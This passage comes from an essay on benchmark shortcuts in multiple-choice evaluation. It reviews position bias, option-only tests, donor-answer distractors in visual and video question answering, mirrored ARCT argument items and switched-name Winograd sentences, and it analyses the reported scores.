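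The large excesses could come from memory, because the exam and its answers have been public since 2024. To check this, Ovcharov hid one distractor and asked models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so almost word for word in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so they may have seen parts of the exam in training. But they found the key no more often on those items than on the others. Ovcharov did not run this check on GPT-5.6, which had the highest score.

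### Forcing the key into each slot

Subtracting the habit gives only an estimate, because a model's picks reflect both its habit and what it reads. For a more direct test, Ovcharov took 400 of the filtered items, with the question still hidden, and put the correct answer in each of the four slots in turn, keeping the distractors in the same relative order.

If a model ignores the content of the options, its four accuracies should add up to one, apart from sampling error. A higher sum means that the content helped the model choose the key. A model that always chose the key would have a sum of four.

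| Model | Sum of the four accuracies | Average accuracy (95% interval) | Gap between best and worst slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 1.085 | 27.1% (23.9–30.4%) | 18.0 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.427 | 35.7% (32.5–38.9%) | 52.8 points |
| GPT-5.6 | 2.009 | 50.2% (46.1–54.2%) | 8.5 points |

Sonnet got 12.2% right with the correct answer at A and 65.0% with it at D. Testing only one of these arrangements would have placed it either far below chance or above GPT-5.6. Nova Pro also clearly favors certain positions, but its average is consistent with chance. GPT-5.6 chooses each position almost equally often and is right about half the time wherever the correct answer is placed.

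The sum also gives a rough idea of how often a model recognises the key. Suppose it does so on a share r of the items and follows its position habit on the rest. The recognised items count in all four arrangements, so the sum is 4r + (1 − r), and therefore

r = (sum − 1) / 3

This gives 34% for GPT-5.6 and 14% for Sonnet. The calculation may be too simple for Sonnet, because it implies a score of at least 14% in every slot, and Sonnet scored only 12.2% at A. Sonnet's habit may sometimes keep it from picking a key it would otherwise pick, although a gap this small could also be chance.

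Position bias can also affect scores when the model can see the question. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved all the correct answers in MMLU to the same position, testing each position in turn. LLaMA-30B scored 68.2% when the correct answers were all at A and 41.2% when they were all at D. They concluded that the model's preference for particular letters was a main cause, since the bias usually shrank when they removed the letters. On the judges' exam, position itself seems to matter more than the label. Sonnet picked the first option 9% to 10% of the time whether its label was a Latin letter, a Cyrillic letter or a number.

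Position bias is now smaller in large models, at least in English. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on MMLU in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. When the models answered directly and without worked examples, the gap between the best and worst slot was 15.3 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. But on Chinese questions, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points even when prompted to think step by step. Testers still need to balance the slots in a swap test, particularly in languages other than English.

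### A law exam with nothing to recognise

Ovcharov ran the option-only test on *LEXam* to check that the test does not produce high scores by itself. Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) built this benchmark from law exams at the University of Zurich. In its multiple-choice items, the stem lists numbered statements and the options only refer to them, so the options alone contain no legal content to recognise. For example, the key to an item in Hugging Face's *LEXam gemma 2 9b it test* is "ii and iv".

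On 1,655 four-option items, Sonnet 4.6 scored 64.2% and GPT-5.6 scored 80.8% with the question visible. With it hidden, both scored 22.8%, so GPT-5.6 had no advantage when the models saw only the options, which contained no law.

Ovcharov describes 22.8% as chance, although its 95% interval, from 20.8% to 24.9%, ends just below 25%. The way Fan and colleagues made the options may have left a faint cue. They drew the distractors at random from the wrong combinations of statements, whereas the key depends on which statements the examiners made true. Keys and distractors could therefore differ slightly, for instance in how many statements they include.

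Ovcharov concludes that the format of the options decides whether they can give the answer away. The evidence comes from only two exams, which also differ in country, language and the way their distractors were made. Still, the explanation is convincing, because a reader can't judge whether "ii and iv" is good law without seeing the statements. For the same reason, donor answers would not work on LEXam, since "ii and iv" taken from another question might also be correct for the new one.

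## Recycled answers in visual and video question answering

In a question about a picture, a model can use the image as well as the stem and the options. A donor answer may fit the image, the stem, both or neither, and the shortcuts it blocks depend on which of these it fits. By 2017, builders of visual benchmarks were using donor answers as distractors because models could often spot the distractors that people had written.

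### Donors from the same image and from similar questions

Chao, Hu and Sha (2017), in *Being Negative but Constructively*, studied Visual7W, a benchmark of four-option questions about photographs. The people who wrote its distractors saw the question and the key but not the photograph. If the question asks which animal is running and the key is "dog", they might add "tiger", "lion" and "cat". A photograph of a dog in a park rules out all three, even for someone who hasn't read the question. People who saw only the photograph and the options got 75.3% right, and those who saw only the question and the options got 36.4%.

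Chao and colleagues trained a small neural network on about 70,000 of these items, then trained it again without the image, the question or both. It scored 52.9% from the options alone, compared with 65.7% when it also had the image and question. How often each answer appeared as a key or a distractor explains much of the options-only score. Each distinct key was correct for 3.6 questions on average. With three distractors per question, it would have appeared as a distractor 10.7 times if reuse had been balanced, but it did so only 7.2 times. A simple rule that favoured answers more common as keys than as distractors scored 48.7%.

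They then replaced the distractors with two kinds of donor. Same-image donors are the correct answers to other questions about the same photograph. Every option then fits the photograph, so seeing the photograph without the stem should not help. Similar-question donors are the correct answers to similarly worded questions, usually about other photographs. Every option is then a sensible reply to the stem, so the model needs the photograph to choose between them.

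| What the network saw | Original distractors | Three same-image donors | Three similar-question donors | Three of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options only | 52.9% | 27.0% | 34.1% | 17.7% |
| Image and options | 62.4% | 27.3% | 55.0% | 23.6% |
| Question and options | 58.2% | 84.1% | 40.7% | 37.8% |
| Everything | 65.7% | 84.1% | 57.6% | 52.0% |
| Chance | 25% | 25% | 25% | 14.3% |

Taking the wrong options from other questions about the same image prevents a model from finding the answer from the image alone, but it makes the question alone almost sufficient. If the question asks what vehicle is in the picture and only one option is a vehicle, the picture isn't needed. The network scored 84.1% from the question and options, and adding the photograph did not improve its score. When the wrong options came from similar questions instead, adding the photograph raised the score from 40.7%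 to 57.6%.

Using both kinds of donor together gives the best test of whether a model combines the image with the question. It also lowers chance accuracy, because there are seven options. On a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, the option-only network's score fell from 0.37 with the original distractors to 0.04 with both kinds. The full network's score fell only from 0.54 to 0.44.

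Chao and colleagues retrained the network for each set of distractors, so these figures do not come from a swap test on a fixed model. They show what a model can learn from each set, which may differ from what a network trained on the original items relied on.

The way a tester draws donors can also create a cue. In another experiment, Chao and colleagues added six random donors to each original item, making ten options in all. When they drew each distinct correct answer with equal probability, the option-only network scored 39.6%. When they drew each answer in proportion to how often it was correct, it scored 11.6%, close to the 10% expected by chance.

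Suppose "white" is the correct answer to 100 questions and "a broken umbrella" to only one. If a tester draws distractors evenly from the list of distinct answers, both appear as distractors equally often, so "white" is much more likely than "a broken umbrella" to be correct when it appears as an option. The tester can avoid this by picking a question at random and using its correct answer as the distractor.

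### Adversarial Matching

*From Recognition to Cognition* (Zellers et al., 2018) introduced Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR), a benchmark of about 290,000 questions on film stills, such as why one person is pointing at another. Crowd workers wrote only the questions, the correct answers and the reasons for them. The distractors come from a method called Adversarial Matching, which reuses each correct answer as a distractor for exactly three other questions. Every answer therefore appears four times and is correct once, so an option's text alone gives it a 25% chance of being correct.

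A good donor must be relevant to the question without meaning the same as the key. For question i and the correct answer to question j, the method calculates a weight:

W(i, j) = log P_rel(question i, answer j) + λ log(1 − P_sim(answer i, answer j))

P_rel is one model's estimate of the probability that answer j is a valid reply to question i. P_sim is another model's estimate of the probability that answer j means the same as the key or that one implies the other. The method assigns each question one donor, using each answer once, to maximise the total weight. It does this three times, and in the later rounds it also penalises similarity to the donors already chosen for that question.

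The number λ sets the balance between relevance and similarity. Suppose one donor has a relevance of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.8, and another has 0.5 and 0.1. With λ at 0.1, their weights are −0.27 and −0.70, so the first ranks higher even though it probably means the same as the key. With λ at 1, the weights are −1.71 and −0.80, so the second does. A higher λ therefore makes the items easier for both people and models. Zellers and colleagues had crowd workers try 100 items at several settings and chose λ = 0.1 for the answers, a setting at which people got about 90% right.

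BERT scored 27.6% when trained on the options alone, and 53.8% when also given the question but no image. On four earlier benchmarks, where people had generally written the distractors, option-only scores ranged from 33.8% to 45.8%. Each question in those benchmarks had five options, so chance was 20%.

The reuse was not quite exact, however, because VCR marks people with tags such as "person1", and the method rewrote a donor's tags to suit the new image. This sometimes produced nonsense such as "person1 is kissing person1", which the relevance model was meant to filter out. The method also matched answers only within groups that used the same pronouns, because otherwise gender would have revealed many of the correct answers.

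### A fixed ranking can still beat chance

Even exact reuse does not guarantee a chance score. For example, three two-option questions could have the keys a, b and c, with each key used once as a distractor. A cue reader that prefers a to b and b to c will answer as follows.

| Question | Key | Distractor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | a, correct |
| 2 | b | c | b, correct |
| 3 | c | a | a, wrong |

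It scores 2/3 without reading a question, although each answer is correct in exactly half of its appearances. The reverse ranking scores 1/3. Of the six possible rankings, three score 2/3 and three score 1/3, so the average is 1/2. Equal reuse therefore gives chance accuracy only on average over all rankings, and a particular model may score higher or lower.

In a longer cycle of n two-option questions, a ranking can get n − 1 right, but only if it follows the order in which the method assigned the donors. Such a match is unlikely by accident but possible if the method has a pattern. For example, if the method usually gave a question a donor that was vaguer than the key, a cue reader that preferred specific answers would beat chance. Balepur and Rudinger's question pairs rule this out because both questions in a pair have the same two options.

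A model that compares the options can do better still, because it isn't tied to one ranking. An answer that stands out in one list may resemble the other options in another.

### Word overlap and the odd one out in VCR

Equal reuse also doesn't remove cues that link an option to the question. *A Case Study of the Shortcut Effects in Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (Ye and Kovashka, 2021) gives the example of a VCR item that asks what person1 thinks of person2's dress. The key, that person1 thinks person2 looks stunning in her dress, repeats both tags and the word "dress", while one of the distractors is just "She does not approve." In 67.8% of VCR items, the key had the most tags in common with the question. Ye and Kovashka point out that people often repeat a question's main words to give a complete answer. A distractor borrowed from another item repeats words from that item's question instead.

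Ye and Kovashka tested whether models used this cue by rewording the options while trying to keep their meaning. They replaced the tags in the key with pronouns and put the question's tag into the distractors. For a question about why person2 is in a rush, the distractor "He used the wrong ingredients to make the meal" became "person2 used the wrong ingredients to make the meal." Several recent models became significantly less accurate. Some of the loss may have come from the unfamiliar wording, since Ye and Kovashka note that any change in the style of the test items can lower scores. A pronoun can also make the key less clear when the picture shows several people.

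Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Bias Mitigation in Multiple-Choice Visual Question Answering and Beyond*, used the overlap in a rule that needs no training and picks the option that shares the most words and short phrases with the question. The rule scored 66.3% on the VCR validation set, higher than the 63.8% that Zellers and colleagues reported on the same set for R2C, a model they had designed for the task and which took the image as input.

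Wang and colleagues also found a cue that a model can use without the question. Within each item, the average similarity in meaning was 0.36 between two distractors but 0.31 between a distractor and the key, so the key tended to be the option least like the others. Ovcharov's donors for the judges' exam had the same fault when he chose them for their similarity to the question.

A RoBERTa model trained on the options alone scored 51.8%, far above BERT's 27.6%. Much of this gap may come from how the models were given the options. BERT rated each option separately, so without the question it could only apply a fixed ranking. If RoBERTa was given all four together, it could also compare them to pick the odd one out.

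Models given both the image and the question seem to have relied on these shortcuts less than they could have. Wang and colleagues selected about 2,700 VCR items that had more balanced word overlap and that three models with partial input could not answer with confidence. On these items, the accuracy of the word-overlap rule fell from 66.3% to 48.7%, while three models with full input lost much less.

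| | All validation items | Selected items |
|---|---|---|
| Word-overlap rule | 66.3% | 48.7% |
| VL-BERT | 75.5% | 72.8% |
| UNITER | 76.7% | 75.0% |
| VILLA | 78.3% | 76.7% |

The selected items still contain some overlap, since the rule stays well above 25%. But if the models had answered mostly by matching words, they should have lost far more than two or three points.

### Hiding the video and hiding the question

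Donor distractors lowered Sonnet's score on the judges' exam to below chance when the question was hidden. A similar swap on questions about surgical videos hardly changed the score, because the tester hid the video but left the question visible.

*SUREON* (Perez, Rau and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from teaching videos in which surgeons explain what they are doing. The questions include which instrument is in use, why the surgeon makes a particular movement and what comes next. A language model wrote the questions and the original distractors from the surgeons' narration. Before choosing the final distractors, Perez and colleagues tested several kinds on Qwen3-VL-8B, giving it the question and options without the video. They tested the model as released and again after fine-tuning it on the same kind of text-only input.

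One kind of distractor set consisted of answers taken from other questions of the same type. Another mixed distractors from three language models told to imitate the length, vocabulary and detail of real correct answers.

| Distractors | Three distractors, before → after fine-tuning | Six distractors, before → after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.7% → 81.8% | Not reported |
| Donor answers | 55.6% → 69.9% | 46.3% → 62.3% |
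| New ones from three language models | 40.1% → 78.9% | 27.7% → 72.5% |
| Chance | 25% | 14.3% |

The donors lowered the untrained model's score by only about two points. Since the model could see the question, it could reject an answer that concerned the wrong organ or operation. In the judges' exam, the model had no question to compare the donors with. Donors make the options' wording similar, so a model can't use wording alone to find the key, but they can also make the key the only option that fits the question. The same thing happened in Visual7W, where the network scored 27.0% on items with same-image donors when it saw only the options and 84.1% when it also saw the question.

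A high score with donor distractors therefore does not show that a model uses the image or video. A test of that needs distractors that fit the question as well as the correct answer does.

Fine-tuning changed which distractors were hardest. Before training, the hardest were the new ones from the language models, but the model's score on them nearly doubled after training, to 78.9%, so they evidently still differed from the real keys in ways it could learn. The donors gave the lowest score after training, probably because every option was a real key, so there was no difference in authorship to detect. The model still gained 14 points with them. It may have become better at matching answers to operations, or learned which answers were common, as the network did in Visual7W.

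Perez and colleagues chose the candidates with the lowest average of the two scores as the benchmark's new distractors. They then removed questions that versions of the same Qwen model could consistently answer without the video, which cut the eligible training questions by 62%. For the validation items, they tried up to 32 sets of distractors, stopping when a further-trained version of Qwen failed.

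This last step lowered Qwen's score without video from 36.5% to 21.4%. The score of Gemma 4 31B, which was not used to choose the distractors, fell only from 23.2% to 22.9%. Much of Qwen's drop may reflect the selection, since the team kept the sets that Qwen had got wrong.

On the finished benchmark, where chance is about 15%, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 52.2% with the video and 31.8% without it. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 13.4% without the video, so the filter again left in questions that a stronger model could answer from the text. But the video added about 20 points to Gemini's score, which suggests Gemini used it on many questions.

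### Distractors that are also correct or obviously wrong

A donor is a correct answer to one question and may also be correct for another. Chao and colleagues filtered out donors that were too close to the key, using a score based on a hierarchy of word meanings. The filter rejected only pairs that scored 0.9 or more. "Lady" and "woman" scored 0.63, below the 0.86 for "cat" and "dog", so "lady" could remain as a distractor when the key was "woman". Some questions also have several good answers. If a photograph has both sky and mountains in the distance, either could answer a question about its background.

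People scored 88.4% on the original Visual7W items and 84.1% on the versions with both kinds of donor. Chao and colleagues suggest that scores dropped because there were seven options instead of four, but donors that were also correct answers could have contributed.

Avoiding such donors can lead to the opposite fault. Wang and colleagues argue that Adversarial Matching puts too much emphasis on making donors different from the key. It also chooses donors without using the image, so they may mention people or objects unrelated to the scene.

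The two faults bias a score in opposite directions. If a share d of the items has one extra correct option, a question reader that picks evenly between the two correct options scores 1 − d/2 instead of 100%. A guesser that can rule out m of the distractors at a glance scores 1/(k − m) instead of 1/k, where k is the number of options. With four options, two obviously wrong distractors raise its score from 25% to 50%.

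Distractors written by language models can have both faults at once. *BenchMarker* audits several revised benchmarks, using language models as judges. MMLU-Pro had more items with implausible distractors than MMLU (17% against 7%) and more with a distractor that was also correct (22% against 10%). One MMLU-Pro question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key is "zero", and one distractor is "does not change".

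Ten models averaged 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro. The share of items with two correct options is 12 points higher in MMLU-Pro. If models split evenly between the two correct options, that increase would account for about six of the 16 points lost. This is a rough estimate, because MMLU-Pro also has more options per question and the judges agreed only moderately with people about writing faults.

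Repairing items automatically carries the same risk. *BenchMarker* gave three language models TruthfulQA items and a list of each item's writing faults, and asked for corrected versions. The share of items with at least two faults fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten items had a new fault. Anyone who makes a swap therefore needs to check the new items for both faults, whether the distractors are donors or newly written.

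### Prior knowledge or patterns in the test

Even with sound distractors, a model may score well without the image because it knows the subject or because it has learned patterns in the benchmark. A single score cannot distinguish these causes. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose distinguishing them by fine-tuning a model on the test itself.

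They split a benchmark's questions into five parts, fine-tune Qwen2-7B on the text of four and test it on the fifth, without images. They repeat this until the model has answered every question without having trained on it. They then subtract the score the same model got before training. Questions it could answer from prior knowledge should count in both scores, so the difference shows what it learned from the other questions in the test.

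| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space and distance in videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (basic visual tasks) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar (questions chosen to require the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| MMMU (questions requiring specialist knowledge) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

For multiple-choice questions, these scores are the average probability that the model gave to the key.

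VSI-Bench and CV-Bench use questions generated from templates, which leave patterns in the answers. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer 2. In CV-Bench questions about which object is closer, books are the answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is the answer in none of the 42 that mention one. A model that has not seen the benchmark can't exploit these patterns. Before training, Qwen scored 25.5 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, about the same as on MMStar, so an ordinary test without images would not have shown the difference between the two benchmarks.

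On MMMU, training hardly helped, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Brown and colleagues conclude that models answer these questions mainly from prior knowledge. A small gain from training therefore shows only that the trained model found few patterns to learn, not that the benchmark requires its images. A stronger model might find more patterns.

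The difference also depends on how the tester scores the answers. If the tester counts correct choices instead of averaging probabilities, the gain on MMMU is 5.4 points rather than −0.7. On CV-Bench, the gain is 18.4 points rather than 13.1 if the model's replies before training are counted as wrong when they contain no usable answer. Part of an apparent gain may therefore come from the model learning to answer in the right format.

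In SUREON, the gain was 14 points with donors and 39 points with the new distractors. By the same reasoning, this suggests that the donors left fewer patterns to learn. However, Perez and colleagues fine-tuned on separate training questions, which Brown and colleagues argue can miss patterns that exist only in the released test.

For text benchmarks, *BenchMarker* separates the two differently, by having models guess the hidden question from the options. It counts a correct choice as a shortcut only if the guess does not match the real question. On TruthfulQA, this reduced the share of items with an apparent shortcut from 83% to 6%. However, the check does not show whether a model worked out the question or remembered it, and the audit found 47% of the TruthfulQA items online.

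Patterns in a benchmark can also mislead people who train models for the same task. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 new questions made from the VSI-Bench templates. Its score with the video rose 20.4 points, from 36.7% to 57.1%, but its score without the video rose 18.8 points. Most of the improvement may therefore have had little to do with the video.

They then removed the 54% of VSI-Bench questions whose answers were easiest to predict from such patterns. The fine-tuned model's advantage from seeing the video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the advantage at 12.4 points on average, so the increase came from which questions were removed rather than how many.

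## Changing the context so that a wrong option becomes correct

Changing the context makes a different option correct without rewording any of them. The tester therefore doesn't have to check whether new options are too easy or also correct, as with donor answers. But the method needs distractors that a small change to the context would make correct, and these are hard to find. Every item in the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT) has one.

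### Claims, reasons and warrants

An ARCT item contains a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants, and the model has to choose the warrant that connects the reason to the claim. A warrant is the unstated assumption that lets a reason support a claim. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, give the example of telling someone to take an umbrella because it is raining. The warrant is that it is bad to get wet. If it were good to get wet, the rain would be a reason not to take an umbrella.

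Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017), in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, built the items from readers' comments on 188 New York Times debates. They wrote two opposing claims for each debate, and crowd workers summarised the reasons in the comments. The workers wrote the wrong option first, by looking for an assumption under which the reason would support the opposite claim. They then changed it as little as possible to make the correct option. For example, one claim is that declawing cats should be illegal, and the reason is that cats need their claws for defence and instinct. The wrong option is "most house cats don't face enemies" and the correct one is "most house cats face enemies".

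The dataset has 1,970 items, 444 of them for testing. People without training in the task scored 79.8%, and people with training scored 90.9%. Niven and Kao trained the large version of BERT on the task 20 times. The best run scored 77%, and the median was 71.2%.

### The word "not"

Niven and Kao doubted that BERT knew enough about the world to do this well. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct option is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong option is that they all do. To answer properly, a reader has to know what a search engine is and how consumer choice relates to monopoly.

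They therefore looked for words that predicted the key, and calculated two figures for each. Coverage is the share of all items in which the word appears in only one of the two warrants. Productivity is the share of those items in which the warrant with the word is the key. The strongest single cue was "not".

A model that picks the warrant with "not" wherever it can, and guesses elsewhere, should score

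coverage × productivity + (1 − coverage) / 2

| Items | Productivity of "not" | Coverage of "not" | Score from this rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 65% | 66% | 60% |
| Validation | 62% | 44% | 55% |
| Test | 52% | 77% | 52% |
| All | 61% | 64% | 57% |

On the test items the rule is barely better than guessing, so "not" alone cannot explain BERT's 77%. Niven and Kao found many other cues, including "is", "do", "are" and "cannot". To estimate the cues' combined effect, they trained BERT on the warrants alone, and its best run scored 71%. The best run was four points higher when BERT also had the reason, and two points higher when it had the claim instead. They added both gains to the 71%, reached 77%, and concluded that cues explained all of BERT's score.

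That sum is weak evidence because the two gains need not be additive, and each figure is the best of 20 runs on 444 items, which gives a margin of error of about four points. BERT may also have used the reason and the claim as intended, as RoBERTa mostly did with the context in Srikanth and Rudinger's experiment.

### Mirrored pairs

Niven and Kao's swap is a better test. The incorrect warrant supports the opposite claim, so they could negate the claim and swap the labels of the two warrants.

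| | Original item | Mirrored item |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly | It is a harmful monopoly |
| Reason | People can choose not to use it | Unchanged |
| Key | Other search engines do not redirect to it | All other search engines redirect to it |
| Distractor | All other search engines redirect to it | Other search engines do not redirect to it |

They kept the originals too, which gave 888 test items. Every word in the warrants now appears equally often in keys and distractors.

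A model that looks only at the warrants must average 50% on such a pair. Suppose it picks "do not redirect" with probability p. It is right with probability p on the original item and 1 − p on the mirrored one, so its expected score is

[p + (1 − p)] / 2 = 1/2

Seeing the reason as well doesn't help, because the reason is the same in both items. This holds whatever the cues are, whereas the expected score with donor answers depends on the cues.

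The guarantee does not cover rules that use the claim. One such rule picks the warrant with "not" if the claim contains "not", and the other warrant if it doesn't. This rule gets both Google items right without any knowledge of monopolies. It gets both items wrong on other pairs, so it beats 50% only if claims and their warrants tend to match in this way. A model can also get both items right without reading the reason, since the two items differ only in the claim.

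### BERT on the mirrored set

BERT's best run scored 53.3% on the mirrored test set, and the mean and median across runs were both about 50%. No run given only the warrants scored above 50.2%.

Two versions of the paper differ on how the models behind these scores were trained. In one, Niven and Kao had retrained them on mirrored data, and models trained on the original data did worse than chance. In the version updated in September 2019, the 53% comes from models trained on the original data. According to a footnote in that version, models trained on negated data can beat chance by using cues that combine claim and warrant.

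The updated account fits the arithmetic better. A model scores 50% on complete pairs no matter how strongly it has learned cues in the warrants. Those cues can push its score below chance only when the negated items are scored separately.

If the updated account is right, BERT hardly used the claim. A run that scores 71% on the original items and 50% on the full set must score 29% on the negated ones, which is the score it would get by giving each negated item the same answer as its original. RoBERTa's low crossover score on ARCT also suggests that models fine-tuned on this dataset made little use of the argument.

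### Failing without lacking the ability

Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". This may be true of what it learned from ARCT's training items, but training on those items rewarded it for following cues. A model that could follow the arguments might still have learned to rely on the cues because they were easier to use, and it would then fail the swap test.

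Training on mirrored data removes that reward. Habernal and colleagues had already tried this with simpler models, which scored at chance. They suggested that the paired items were too similar for such models to tell apart.

In *Reproduction and Revival of the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, Rodrigues, Branco and colleagues (2020) later ran six systems from a 2018 ARCT competition on the mirrored data. They list a mirrored training set of 2,420 items but do not state whether they retrained every system on it.

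| System | Original test items | Mirrored test set |
|---|---|---|
| GIST | 71.4% | 50.0% |
| BLCU NLP | 64.2% | 46.6% |
| NLITrans | 62.3% | 55.5% |
| ECNU | 58.3% | 49.8% |
| SNU IDS | 54.3% | 50.3% |
| TakeLab | 54.1% | 52.3% |

The paper describes the new scores as below the random baseline, but NLITrans is above 50% by more than the margin of error. NLITrans may have followed some of the arguments or used cues that link the claim to a warrant. A score of 50% after retraining would also not prove that a model lacks the ability to follow the arguments, because 2,420 items may be too few to teach it the task. Even on the original data, five of BERT's 20 runs failed to train.

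Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, avoided the problem by not training on ARCT. They joined the reason, a warrant and the claim into one passage, and chose the warrant for which the model gave the passage a higher probability. RoBERTa-large scored 54.3% on the original items and 59.9% on the mirrored set. Since the mirrored set consists of complete pairs, the model must have got both items right in at least about a fifth of them. So at least one model of that period could make some use of the claim, although the method gives no direct comparison with a fine-tuned BERT.

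### Are the negated items harder?

A fall in accuracy could also mean that the new items are unnatural or harder. The claims themselves are probably fine. Each debate in the dataset had two opposing claims, so most of the negated claims in the validation and test sets already existed, and a native speaker wrote the rest.

The mirrored arguments as a whole are less natural. Niven and Kao join the parts of an original item with "and since" and those of a mirrored one with "but since". In one mirrored item, people can choose not to use Google, *but since* all other search engines redirect to it, Google is a harmful monopoly. The item still presents the first part as a reason for the claim, although it is an objection that the warrant overcomes. Another ARCT item argues that marijuana is not a gateway drug because milk isn't one either, and its distractor is "milk is not marijuana". In the mirrored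 item, a remark about milk has to serve as a reason to think that marijuana *is* a gateway drug.

Habernal and colleagues removed the least sensible distractors, but they kept any that scored at least 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 2 for how logical the explanation was. A careful reader could therefore do worse on the negated items. Nobody seems to have tested people on them. Zhou and colleagues' table lists human accuracy as 90.9% on both sets, but that figure comes from trained people answering the original items.

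All nine models that Zhou and colleagues tested scored higher on the mirrored set than on the originals, so the negated items were not harder for them. If half of the mirrored set is original items, RoBERTa-large must have scored about 65.5% on the negated half. Some of the difference may come from a bias toward the distractors' wording, which would lower a model's score on the originals and raise it on the negated items. GPT, for example, scored only 47.1% on the originals.

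If a model finds two-option items too hard and guesses, it will score about 50%. If it scores far below that on the negated items alone, it is probably repeating its answers to the original items rather than guessing.

### Switched names in Winograd sentences

The Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 pronoun puzzles, has context swaps built in. One sentence reads "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large", and the model has to say what "it" refers to. In the paired sentence, "small" replaces "large", and the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase.

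Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, used another swap, exchanging the two candidates. *Exploring Unsupervised Pretraining and Sentence Structure Modelling for Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019) gives an example in which Paul tried to phone George but "wasn't successful". After the swap, George is the caller and the answer changes from Paul to George. A model that simply prefers the name Paul will answer Paul both times.

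The switch doesn't work for every sentence. In one, Sam has broken both ankles and is walking with crutches, so switching "ankles" and "crutches" would have Sam walking with ankles. Three native English speakers checked the switched sentences, which left 131 usable items.

Trichelair and colleagues report accuracy before and after the switch, as well as consistency, the share of items on which the model's answer changes. Consistency does not require correct answers, since with two candidates a model that changes its answer is either right both times or wrong both times.

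If a model guesses independently each time between two options, its answer changes on half of the items, and it gets both versions right on 1/2 × 1/2, or 25% of them. With k options, the figures are 1 − 1/k and 1/k². Other ways of ignoring the meaning give very different results, even at 50% accuracy.

| How the model chooses | Accuracy | Consistency | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses each time | 50% | 50% | 25% |
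| Always prefers the same name | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Always picks the first name mentioned, which is correct in half of the items | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The rule in the last row is perfectly consistent because the names change places along with the correct answer. It would fail on the twin sentences, since the trophy comes first in both but is the answer in only one. A model that always prefers the trophy would fail on them too.

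Trichelair and colleagues do not report how often a model got both versions right, but their other figures determine it. Let A and N be the accuracies before and after the switch, F the consistency and B the share with both versions right. Items that are right both times count twice in A + N, and items where the answer stayed the same count once. Therefore A + N = 2B + (1 − F), and

B = (A + N + F − 1) / 2

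| System | Accuracy, before → after | Consistency | Both right (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 117M, full scoring | 54.2% → 54.2% | 26.7% | 17.6% |
| Ensemble of 14 language models | 63.4% → 53.4% | 44.3% | 30.5% |
| GPT-2 774M, partial scoring | 67.9% → 61.8% | 63.4% | 46.6% |
| Knowledge Hunter | 58.8% → 58.8% | 90.1% | 53.8% |

Full scoring uses the probability of the whole sentence, and partial scoring uses only the words after the inserted name.

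The small GPT-2 gave the same name both times on nearly three quarters of the items, and it got both versions right less often than random guessing would. Comparing only its accuracies before and after the switch doesn't reveal this. With 131 items, the margin of error around 50% is about 8.6 points, so chance could explain its accuracy but not its consistency.

Knowledge Hunter is a rule-based system that searches the web for evidence without using the candidates' names, so switching the names cannot affect it. This design makes its consistency high, and the figure is below 100% only because Trichelair and colleagues assume a random guess where the system found no evidence. It is still wrong on about four items in ten.

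### Giving a point only for both

*Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposes scoring Winograd twins together, with a point only if the model gets both right. This lowers the chance level from 50% to 25%. After training on WinoGrande, a larger set of similar sentences, RoBERTa-large scored 89.7% on single sentences and 79.4% on pairs.

These two figures are consistent with 136 pairs, of which RoBERTa got both sentences right in 108, only one right in 28 and both wrong in none. If the errors had come from independent guesses, we would expect about 14 pairs with both sentences wrong alongside the 28 with one right. It seems that when RoBERTa failed, it gave the same answer for both sentences.

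Pair scoring does not remove every shortcut. When Elazar and colleagues deleted the two candidates from the sentence, RoBERTa still got 40.4% of the pairs right. They regard the remaining text as nonsense and take any score above chance as a sign that the model is using cues. I am less sure, because RoBERTa was still given the candidates as answer options. Someone who reads that something "doesn't fit into" something else because "it is too large" can work out whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase.

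*WinoWhat* (2025) notes that models had passed 90% on the original challenge by 2019, amid doubts about whether they relied on cues or leaked answers. However, according to *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), evaluators most commonly score WinoGrande one sentence at a time rather than by pair.

### Recent language models

Large language models now do well on the original ARCT items. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores of 0.908 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.876 for Qwen3-32B with four worked examples in the prompt, and 0.865 and 0.850 without examples. F1 combines a model's precision and recall for each answer.

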